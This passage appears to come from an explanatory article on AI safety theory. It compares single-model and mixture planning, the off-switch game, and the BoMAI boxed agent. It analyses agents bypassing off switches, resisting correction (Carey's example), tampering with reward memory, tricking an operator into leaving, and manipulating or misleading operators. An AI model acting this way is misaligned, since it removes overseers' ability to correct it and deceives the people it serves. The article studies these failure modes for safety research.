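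Differing aims are a further obstacle for adversaries. If one wants the agent to build a machine and another wants it to destroy the machine, their false predictions may cancel out. Xu gives several reasons why this may not protect the agent. One simple universe may hold most of the adversarial weight, or adversaries with different values may care about different decisions. A hundred equal rivals could also take turns, each acting on about one decision in a hundred. Taking turns works well against the single-model rule if the adversary acting ranks first. It works poorly against a mixture, because the other ninety-nine would predict honestly and outweigh the one that acts.

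### What a deliberate error costs

When hypotheses give probabilities, an error reduces an adversary's weight without ruling it out. Suppose only the truth and an adversary remain, and the adversary has 1,000 times as much weight. The agent considers an action that has a 99% chance of causing an accident, but the adversary puts the chance at 1%. If the agent acts and the accident happens, the odds in the adversary's favour fall by a factor of 99, to about 10 to 1. After a second accident of the same kind, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the truth.

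| | Chance of an accident: single model | Chance of an accident: mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first accident | 1% | 1.1% |
| After one accident | 1% | 9.8% |
| After two accidents | 99% | 90% |

If the agent refuses to act when the estimated risk is above 5%, it stops after the first accident under the mixture and after the second under the single-model rule. Neither rule prevents the first accident, which may be disastrous on its own.

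In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one reader argued that the bounds on total error make such adversaries harmless. Another replied that an adversary can stay well within the bound by predicting almost everything correctly and making its errors only when they do the most damage. The mixture's bound is consistent with this reply, since for a 100-bit true hypothesis it allows 34 almost completely wrong predictions. Christiano similarly noted that the boxed agent's long-run guarantee allows adversaries to cause trouble any finite number of times.

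According to Wyeth, the danger shrinks with time if the agent survives. A hypothesis that departs from the truth at one particular moment has to specify that moment, and few moments have short descriptions. For example, at most 1,023 of the first million steps can have a description shorter than 10 bits. As the moments with short descriptions pass without interference, the hypotheses that predicted interference then lose weight. But description lengths grow very slowly, so Wyeth allows that the fear of interference could influence an agent for many years, especially around important decisions. Threats about actions that the agent never takes can last even longer.

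### Hypotheses that are already teams

Cohen's claim that adversaries can't team up under the single-model rule assumes that each hypothesis contains only one adversary. But the class of all computable hypotheses includes programs that run several others and average their predictions, and a universal machine fed with random bits comes close to averaging the predictions of all of them.

Cohen ran into this problem when choosing a prior for the boxed agent. He wrote that if the prior depended only on the length of a machine's description, universal machines would dominate it, which "defeats the purpose" of using a single model. The agent would nominally use one hypothesis, but its predictions would be those of a mixture, and adversarial hypotheses could combine within that mixture.

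A short calculation shows when this happens. Suppose it takes c bits to describe the hypothesis that averages everything. As before, M(x) and μ(x) are the probabilities that the mixture and the truth give to the data, and w is the truth's prior weight. The averaging hypothesis then ranks above the truth when:

2^(−c) · M(x) > w · μ(x)

The truth's share of the posterior is w · μ(x) / M(x), so the condition is that this share is below 2^(−c). If c is 20, a built-in mixture outranks the truth while the truth has less than about a millionth of the posterior.

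The same reasoning applies to a smaller team. A hypothesis that averages a group of adversaries costs some extra bits, because it has to specify who belongs to the group and combine their predictions. It outranks the truth only if the extra cost is less than:

log₂(the group's share of the posterior / the truth's share)

In the first case above, the twelve adversaries have 60% of the posterior and the truth has 40%, so the team can be more probable than the truth only if combining its members adds less than about 0.6 bits. No realistic way of combining twelve programs adds so little, so Cohen's claim holds. If the adversaries have half of the posterior and the truth has a millionth, the limit is about 19 bits. That could be enough if a simple rule picks out all the team's members, for example every universe with a certain kind of physics.

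A team may not need a separate averaging program, because one simulated universe can contain many civilisations that reach an agreement before they try to influence anyone. Christiano thinks adversaries are reasonably likely to make such agreements early, to avoid wasting resources on competing with each other. The agent would then have a single hypothesis whose predictions serve a single plan.

A designer can exclude universal machines by limiting how much computation a hypothesis may use, but this doesn't exclude a program that averages a few fast hypotheses. The single-model rule's protection against teams of adversarial hypotheses is therefore weakest early in learning, when the true hypothesis has only a tiny share of the posterior. Protection improves as data rules out hypotheses that are wrong but not adversarial. Data doesn't rule out adversarial hypotheses while they predict as well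 as the true one, so the true hypothesis's share can stay small until their predictions diverge from its own.

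## Choosing actions from one model or from the average

A forecaster sees the outcome whatever it predicts, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it has to decide what to find out as well as what to do.

A planner that uses a single model has no reason to test that model, because it treats the model as true and expects no test to change that belief. It may still give up some reward to learn something the model leaves open, such as which card is on top of a shuffled deck. A planner that uses the mixture expects some actions to shift the weights of its hypotheses, and when it values those actions, it counts the better decisions it could make afterwards.

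### What an experiment is worth

Suppose an agent runs a machine for 100 days. On the old setting the machine makes goods worth 10 a day, and all the agent's hypotheses predict this. The agent has never used the new setting. One hypothesis, with a posterior weight of 0.6, predicts that the new setting spoils materials worth 20 a day. The other, with a weight of 0.4, predicts that it makes goods worth 30 a day.

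For a single day, the new setting is worth 0 on average, which is less than 10. But the agent can try it for one day and then use the better setting for the other 99:

0.6 × (−20 + 99 × 10) + 0.4 × (100 × 30) = 582 + 1,200 = 1,782

The old setting brings in only 1,000 over the same period, so the mixture planner runs the trial. The single-model planner uses only the hypothesis with weight 0.6, under which the trial loses 30, so it never tries the new setting. If the other hypothesis is true, it forgoes 2,000 over the 100 days.

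Suppose that a bad setting also wrecks the machine on the first day. The mixture planner still values the trial at 1,188, so it goes ahead despite a 60% chance of wrecking the machine. The single-model planner does not run the trial.

| | Old setting throughout | One-day trial, by the single model | One-day trial, by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad setting spoils a day's materials | 1,000 | 970 | 1,782 |
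| A bad setting also wrecks the machine | 1,000 | −20 | 1,188 |

The single-model planner is cautious here only because the pessimistic hypothesis has the larger weight. If the weights are reversed, it uses the new setting from the first day and calculates no risk, even if a wreck would also injure people. The mixture planner takes such harm into account and rejects the trial if a wreck would do further damage worth more than about 313 with the original weights, or more than 1,980 with the weights reversed.

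A safe inspection would be better than a trial. If an engineer could say in advance whether the new setting is bad, the agent could expect 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 3,000 = 1,800. In the version where the machine can break, the mixture planner would therefore give up as much as 612 for the inspection, while the single-model planner would give up nothing. More generally, decision theorists have shown that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that trusts its own probabilities, because the agent can always ignore it.

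Mixture planners also stop experimenting at some point, and they can stop too soon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a prior probability of one half to the hypothesis that it always gives 0. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected average reward, with later rewards discounted, from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it always gives 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent never tries it again. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 150, the agent never finds out. A single-model planner would never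 try the second action at all, because the most probable hypothesis from the start is that it always gives 0.

### Right about what it does, wrong about what it avoids

Hutter applies his theorem about long-range predictions to an agent with a fixed *policy*, which is a complete rule for choosing actions. If rewards r lie between 0 and 1 and each step of delay multiplies their worth by γ, the policy's value is:

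value = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

While the agent follows the policy, it can estimate this value with whichever model MDL currently selects. If the true environment is among the hypotheses, the estimate converges to the true value with probability one. The value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the true environment's, and this distance shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.99, the value is at most 100, and a distance of 0.001 limits the error to at most 0.1.

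Hutter says that the result is weaker than it looks. A planning agent has to compare its current policy with others that it isn't following, and the theorem doesn't cover those. He warns that following the policy with the highest MDL estimate is often a bad idea, because that policy does not explore properly. In the machine example, the single-model planner's estimate is exactly right for the old setting but wrong for the new one.

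He also gives a practical reason to plan with one model anyway. If every hypothesis is a *Markov decision process*, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, then the model that MDL selects is one too, and standard planning methods work on it. The mixture generally isn't a Markov decision process, because the whole history bears on which hypothesis is true, and Hutter calls it a "nightmare to deal with".

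Averaging does not by itself correct errors about untried actions. In the machine example, the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4 after a thousand days on the old setting, because both hypotheses predict the same results for that setting. If a mixture planner refuses the trial because of the possible damage, its estimate of the risk therefore stays the same, even if the trial would do no damage.

The "dogmatic" prior from the previous section is the extreme case. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* builds it from an ordinary mixture and any computable policy, as follows:

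1. Define a "hell" hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, and predicts zero reward forever after any deviation.
2. Give the hell hypothesis 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary mixture, where ε is a small number.
3. While the agent follows the policy, both give every observation the same probability, so the hell hypothesis keeps its share of 1/(1 + ε).
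4. Deviating is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε) of the maximum reward. The agent never deviates as long as it expects more than ε from the policy.

With ε = 0.01, the hell hypothesis keeps 99% of the weight forever, and an agent that expects just 2% of the maximum reward stays with its policy. In a task that rewards correct bit predictions, an agent with such a prior may keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

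The paper describes priors of this kind as unnatural, but they can be close to an ordinary prior in one respect. On the universal computer that gives rise to the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, simulating the ordinary computer takes only 7 extra bits. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because no threat about the future can deter it. In some classes of worlds, the Bayes-optimal agent also eventually acts optimally whatever its prior, but in those worlds it can recover from any mistake.

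### Exploring enough means trying everything

Extra exploration can ease the problem of bad priors, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, but a guarantee requires a lot of it.

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability one to the best value still attainable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets this standard provided it doesn't look too far ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

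Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent with this guarantee must try every computable course of action, of any finite length, again and again. Suppose an agent has pressed a certain button five times and never presses it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the sixth press. In that environment the agent would stay far below the best attainable value, so it doesn't have the guarantee. The same argument works for any number of presses and for any sequence of actions in any situation that keeps coming up. The argument relies on the assumption that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, but the conclusion also holds without that assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

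If one of those sequences can destroy the agent, it eventually will, unless destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognisable opportunities for it stop recurring. With a 1% chance of destruction at each attempt, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. For a capable agent in the real world, destruction becoming inaccessible would mean a great loss of ability, which Cohen and colleagues call being "incapacitated".

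An agent in an inescapable trap also counts as optimal under this standard, which compares the agent with the best it can do from its present position. Much research on learning agents avoids the issue by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misdirected the field, and they find it reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the likely benefit. But which risks the agent takes then depends on its prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) responds to both results by leaving exploration to trusted mentors.

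### Acting on a hypothesis drawn at random

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, is a third way to use the posterior. The agent draws one hypothesis according to posterior weight, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. Mitchell's compromise also draws one hypothesis this way, but uses it to make a prediction. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version that keeps each hypothesis for about as long as the agent looks ahead, so that a plan has time to work before the agent drops it.

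"Thompson Sampling Is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments" studies an agent that repeatedly draws one hypothesis from its posterior and for a while follows the policy that is best under it. The paper proves that if the truth is among a countable set of hypotheses, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value goes to zero. The posterior weight of the truth doesn't fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what happens under the policy that is really best. The agent also eventually draws a false hypothesis that predicts more reward, and then tests that prediction. If the world always allows recovery from mistakes, the average reward the agent loses per step by not knowing the truth from the start also goes to zero. Without that condition, one early mistake can permanently reduce the reward the agent can get.

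Thompson sampling plans with one model at a time, so, like the single-model rule, it ignores any danger that model doesn't predict. In the machine example, each draw has a 40% chance of selecting the optimistic hypothesis, and the agent then uses the new setting however much harm a wreck would do. If the new setting does wreck the machine, the chance that the agent avoids it through ten draws is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The mixture planner would refuse to try the setting if the harm were large enough. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that an agent must enter every trap to meet their standard of optimality, because any trap could conceal a large reward.

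A group of adversarial hypotheses with 2% of the posterior would also determine all of the agent's actions in one period out of fifty, on average. If the group's share stays at 2%, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 periods is 87%.

Drawing a model at random, as Thompson sampling does, can waste effort even where nothing is dangerous. Leike and colleagues give an example with n + 1 slot machines. The first pays slightly less than 1, one of the others pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. Suppose n is 1,000 and the first machine pays 0.999. A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future enough keeps playing the first machine and loses a total of 1 over 1,000 plays, compared with always playing the best machine. A Thompson sampler searches for the machine that pays 1 and loses about 500. Even so, it may remain ignorant about much of its world, since it tries only policies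 that are optimal under some hypothesis.

### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent may be unsure about its goal as well as its world. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about its goal can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off.

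Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average. If the human knows the action's value and always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. The robot gains 4.5 by waiting, for the same reason that the agent with the machine gains from an inspection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

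Now let the robot replace its uncertainty with one number, and let the human make the wrong decision 5% of the time:

| What the robot believes about the action's worth | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of 10, 30% chance of −15 | 2.5 | 7 | 6.4 |
| The most probable value, 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| The average value, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

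A robot that uses either single number has nothing to learn from the human. It is indifferent between acting and waiting if the human never makes mistakes, and prefers to bypass the off switch if the human occasionally does. The robot that keeps both possibilities would still wait even if the human were wrong up to 39% of the time.

The last row matters because it comes from averaging. In many planning problems, an agent can replace its uncertainty about rewards with the average reward without changing its behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this substitution works only if the agent can't learn more about the reward. A robot that averages before it hears from the human loses its reason to wait, as does one that picks the most probable value. To keep that reason, the robot has to keep the possibilities separate and treat the human's decision as evidence about which is true.

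For a robot whose belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive a formula for how much it gains by waiting:

gain = σ² × (how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's worth) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

At σ = 0, only the part that counts against waiting is left. A larger σ, meaning more uncertainty, favours waiting, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants proposes worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a balance between a robot that is too sure of itself to accept correction and one that asks too often to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone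 only if it is uncertain.

A robot shouldn't always defer, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

### When the model of the human is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares several ways for a robot to infer what a person wants from their orders. The robot assumes that the person cares about certain features of each action, such as speed or comfort, and usually but not always orders the best action. After each order, the robot estimates how much each feature matters to the person and takes the action that its estimate favours, even if that means disobeying.

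If the robot's assumptions are correct, the best estimate is the average over the posterior. A robot that uses this estimate never does worse, on average, than one that obeys blindly, and it does better unless the person's orders are always optimal. Averaging does no harm here because the robot calculates the average after hearing the order.

When the assumptions may be wrong, the *maximum likelihood* estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the preferences that best explain the orders, has two advantages. With it, the robot follows the first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. Neither MAP nor the posterior average guarantees this, and MAP can disobey a first order that the average would follow. Maximum likelihood also leads to the same actions even if the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is, because the misjudgement multiplies all the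 estimated preferences by the same factor. With the posterior average, that misjudgement changes how much weight the orders get relative to the prior, which can change what the robot does.

A more serious error is to leave out something the person cares about. In simulations with the maximum likelihood robot, missing features made it less obedient than it should have been, sometimes so much that blind obedience would have worked better. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient, and it still outperformed blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also suggest having the robot obey its first ten orders and check what share it would have obeyed if each had been its first. A low share suggests that features are missing, in which case the robot keeps obeying.

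So a single estimate can be safer than the average when the model is wrong. But the estimate that does well here is maximum likelihood, not the MAP estimate that the single-model rule would use, and it guarantees obedience only to the first order. As the robot learns, it disobeys more often, until it follows only the orders it considers optimal.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that uncertainty doesn't help if every possibility the robot considers contains the same mistake. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In half of those cases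 it loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases, which is more than the human can ever gain.

Adding a shutdown command to the example makes no difference, because the faulty robot is still unsure of the action's worth but sees no possibility in which stopping is better. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can get an average of 0.9. Even then, a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified component, not on the whole prior being right, but he shows that several simple ways to do this also fail. He cites the test by Milli and colleagues as a safeguard that covers only some kinds of error.

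### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely:

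| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore does best by bypassing the user half of the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what the user wants.

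Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less often. They note that the original result assumes asking the human carries no penalty.

A robot that defers to a human because the human has useful information will do so only while the human is the best source of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if the robot can learn about the human's preferences in some other way, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this among the conditions that can undo the result, along with irrational humans and overconfident agents. In the example with values of 10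 and −15, the human's decision is worth 4.5 to the robot at first. Once the robot has learned the true value elsewhere, the decision is worth nothing to it, and if the human sometimes errs, leaving the switch in place lowers the expected value of the outcome.

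## A boxed agent built on its single best model

In the off-switch game, the robot accepts human control because the human knows something useful. Michael Cohen's boxed agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), instead has reason to leave the outside world alone because nothing it could gain there would arrive in time to count toward its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe the agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and prove that, under certain assumptions, it eventually has no reason to seek power outside its room. They presented the work at AAAI in 2020, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* extends it. No computer could run BoMAI, because it has to consider every computable world.

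The design responds to a problem with agents that maximise a numerical reward. A capable enough agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever issues it and stopping people from interfering.

### The room and the mentor

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step of an episode, it prints text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses a button to leave, the remaining steps are given zero reward before the door opens. BoMAI plans only for the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until that reward is fixed.

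The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it. One reader of the post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* replied that he would not trust any box to hold a superintelligent AI, because it might find a physical channel that nobody knows about.

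At the start of each episode, BoMAI finds its most probable world-model and the best plan under it. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead:

chance of a mentor episode = the smaller of 1 and η × (expected information gain)

Here η is a constant, and the information gain is the KL divergence between BoMAI's posteriors, over both world-models and the mentor's possible policies, before and after the episode. BoMAI uses only its most probable hypothesis to decide what to do, but it averages over all its hypotheses to decide when to ask for help, so it isn't a pure single-model agent.

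Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of the mentor's chances of taking over in each episode have a finite expected sum, because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty to remove. The chance of a mentor episode therefore falls toward zero, though the mentor may never stop taking over completely. If the chance in episode i were 1/i, the squares would add up to about 1.6, but the mentor would still take over about 14 times in the first million episodes, and occasionally after that.

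They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor would. In the long run:

true reward of BoMAI's plan
≈ its model's estimate for that plan
≥ its model's estimate for the mentor's policy
≈ true reward of the mentor's policy

The first step follows from Hutter's theorem on MDL's long-range predictions. The second holds because BoMAI picks the plan with the highest estimate. The third depends on the mentor episodes, which supply data about actions that BoMAI would not have chosen on its own. The theorem assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight.

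### Two hypotheses about reward

Planning for one episode at a time isn't enough, because the computer stores the rewards in memory, and someone could change the memory later. BoMAI's hypotheses include these two:

- **Operator hypothesis:** the reward is the number that the operator enters.
- **Memory hypothesis:** the reward is the number that the computer's memory holds for that step at some later time, such as a year afterwards.

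Under the memory hypothesis, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that leads someone or something to overwrite the memory. Power in the outside world would then be useful to BoMAI again.

As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses give the same probability to everything BoMAI has observed, so the odds between them stay the same. Hutter's theorem doesn't help, because it covers only the actions BoMAI takes. An experiment could distinguish the hypotheses only by tampering with the memory, so BoMAI has to rely on its prior to favor one over the other.

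### A prior that penalises memory

Under the operator hypothesis, a program can predict an episode by tracking only the room, and can wait until the episode ends to update the outside world. Under the memory hypothesis, a program has to work out later events in the outside world before it can output the current reward.

BoMAI's prior turns this into a difference in weight. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode it outputs observations and rewards, but its working memory is limited to ℓ cells. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. The model's prior weight includes a factor of β^ℓ, where the designer chooses β between 0 and 1.

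If the memory hypothesis needs ten more cells than the operator hypothesis, this factor favours the operator hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1 at β = 1/2, and by 10²⁰ to 1 at β = 1/100. The 2021 version also counts the machine's internal states, because doubling their number adds as much storage as one extra cell.

Cohen's first version penalised computing time instead. Christiano pointed out that a short program could work out the predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table. The penalty covered only the time a model used during episodes, not the time spent building the table. Christiano estimated that the penalty would start to matter only after BB(10¹²) episodes, where BB is the busy beaver function, which eventually outgrows every function a computer can calculate. Cohen accepted the point and revised the prior, then replaced the revised version with the memory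 penalty. In the 2021 version, a table that a machine uses during an episode counts towards the machine's memory use.

### The proof of eventual benignity

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its rewards match some real-world quantity whatever actions BoMAI takes, and if the actions in an episode can't influence that quantity through the outside world. The number the operator enters is such a quantity, unlike the later contents of the memory.

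The proof rests on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption. It states that any world-model that is not benign, but predicts the results of BoMAI's own policy to within a small enough error ε, uses more space than the true world-model. The argument then has three steps:

1. By Hutter's theorem, the top-ranked model's predictions for BoMAI's own policy eventually come within ε of the truth and stay there.
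2. As in Hutter's proof for an infinite class, combine all the models that use more space than the truth into one weighted average. The probability that this average gives the data at least c times as much probability as the truth does, infinitely often, is at most 1/c. If β is so small that the truth has more than c times the prior weight of all these models together, then with probability at least 1 − 1/c they eventually stop ranking first for good.
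3. From then on, the top-ranked model is accurate and uses no more space than the truth. By the assumption, it must be benign.

As β approaches zero, c can be as large as we like, so the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches one.

The assumption compares a dangerous model that is only approximately right with a true model that is exactly right. A dangerous model could describe the room a little less precisely and use the memory this saves to model the outside world. To avoid this, the assumption applies only when ε is small enough, but nobody knows how small that is.

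A reader raised a related problem with the first version. To predict the operator, a model may have to simulate what the operator expects to happen outside, and a dangerous model could reuse that computation. Cohen answered that the operator would not imagine everything needed to predict how one episode affects later ones, so a dangerous model would still need some extra computation. The same question arises about whether it would need extra memory.

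### Testing the assumption on game-playing agents

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a set of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, and left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels. For each task, they considered the neural-network agents that scored above the median and selected the one whose widest hidden layer was smallest. They used that width as a proxy for memory, and the number of values describing the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment.

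This gave ten data points, and larger environments generally went with wider networks:

| Task | Values describing the state | Width of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

This is weak evidence. The two walking tasks have the same number of values, but one network is four times as wide as the other, so width also depends on the difficulty of the task or on the programmer's choices. Several of the networks choose actions without predicting the environment. The assumption also covers every dangerous model, including the most compact one, and a general trend can't rule out an exception. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains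 it, but they found no such data.

### What a mixture would change

The single-model rule matters most in the last step of the proof. Once a benign model ranks first, the memory hypothesis has no influence on the plan, whatever weight it still has. If BoMAI planned with the mixture, its predictions for its own policy would still converge, and a small enough β would still keep the total weight of the memory-intensive models low, but that weight would never reach zero.

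Suppose an honest answer earns 9 points in an episode under both hypotheses. A slightly worse answer, which also sets the tampering in motion, earns 8.995 under the operator hypothesis and 10 under the memory hypothesis. If the memory hypothesis has 1% of the weight, the mixture's estimate for the second answer is:

0.99 × 8.995 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 9.005

So the mixture planner starts tampering, as it would whenever the memory hypothesis has more than about 0.5% of the weight. A smaller β can push the weight below this threshold, but the threshold falls if BoMAI finds a way to tamper that loses less reward. If tampering lost no reward under the operator hypothesis, any positive weight on the memory hypothesis would be enough.

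The single-model planner gives the honest answer as long as the operator hypothesis ranks first. If the memory hypothesis ranks first, the planner always tampers. If tampering doesn't reduce its expected reward, a planner with the benign model is indifferent between tampering and not tampering. BoMAI breaks ties arbitrarily, so it could still tamper even though the theorem shows it has no reason to.

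### Answers that only look good

Christiano's main practical objection was that BoMAI's answers need only look good to a human, because its reward depends on what the operator can judge inside the room. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI does better by saying no, because the episode ends if the operator goes to hospital. Christiano added that someone who relied on such a system in a complicated world would soon fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

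Cohen replied that once an agent has no goals outside the room, its failures aren't catastrophic, so people can keep adjusting the set-up until it works. When a convincing proposal turns out to be wrong, the operators learn from it. They can then ask for the best argument against the next proposal, and become better judges with each round. He also suggested putting two agents with opposed rewards in the room to debate each other, or scoring BoMAI on how accurately the operator predicted real events after talking to it.

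Wei Dai doubted that these failures are harmless. He put the probability above 90% that, with long enough episodes and answers, BoMAI's best strategy would be something like hypnosis, or talking the operator into a world view that calls for high rewards. The operator might then spread those ideas outside, even though BoMAI gains nothing from that. Repeated adjustments would raise the chance of a useful answer, but also of a disastrous form of persuasion. Cohen thought such a disaster unlikely unless something was optimising for it.

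### Whether the design could compete

Christiano also asked why anyone with a model of physics good enough for BoMAI would not simply simulate a human and give them a long time to think, which seemed to him both safer and more useful. BoMAI's planner examines every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. Christiano bet that a group of that many humans would do better. He argued that if an algorithm becomes safe only in a limit where it is also hopelessly inefficient, the limit is a poor guide to what happens in practice.

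Cohen answered that BoMAI would start with rough models of the world that need little computation, and he expected it to far surpass humans while still using these models. Engineers could replace the exhaustive search with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising sequences. They would have to check that each shortcut preserved the safety result, which Cohen left for later research.

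### Before the limit

Christiano criticized the theorem itself, arguing that its result follows mostly from considering only behavior in the limit. BoMAI can try to tamper only if its top model mispredicts the result of the actions it then takes. Each time this happens, the false model loses weight, on average. It can happen only finitely often, so BoMAI eventually behaves well even without a special prior against the memory hypothesis, as long as nothing irreversible happens first.

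Cohen conceded that this route exists, but said it works by trial and error with unsafe plans. He wanted a result in which the model's predictions about tampering become harmless without anyone testing them. Christiano replied that this is a stronger result than the theorem proves, and that many things besides memory could cause problems early.

The theorem does not specify how long the early period lasts, and a stricter penalty can lengthen it. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 memory cells and its weight before the memory penalty is 2^(−100). For a 99.9% chance that memory-hungry models eventually stop ranking first, the proof requires β below about 2^(−110). The penalty then reduces the true model's prior weight, w, by a factor of about 2^110,000. The bound on the single-model rule's errors is proportional to 1/w, so it grows by the same factor. A sharper proof might allow a larger β,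 but the designer would still have to choose it without knowing how much memory the true model needs.

While discussing the first version, Cohen suggested letting the mentor control the first E episodes. With a large enough E, the mentor would stay in control until the prior had ruled out simple memory-based models, but not until BoMAI's model was accurate about BoMAI's own plans, because increasing E also delays that point. Cohen could not think of a plausible model that would be dangerous between those two points, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the memory hypothesis.

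The published papers instead argue informally that BoMAI should learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. That belief is enough to make plans to influence the outside world useless to it, and BoMAI should form the belief long before it knows enough about the world to make such plans. This is plausible if the model merely lacks information, but an adversarial hypothesis could still predict every demonstration correctly.

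## Checking for harm against every leading model

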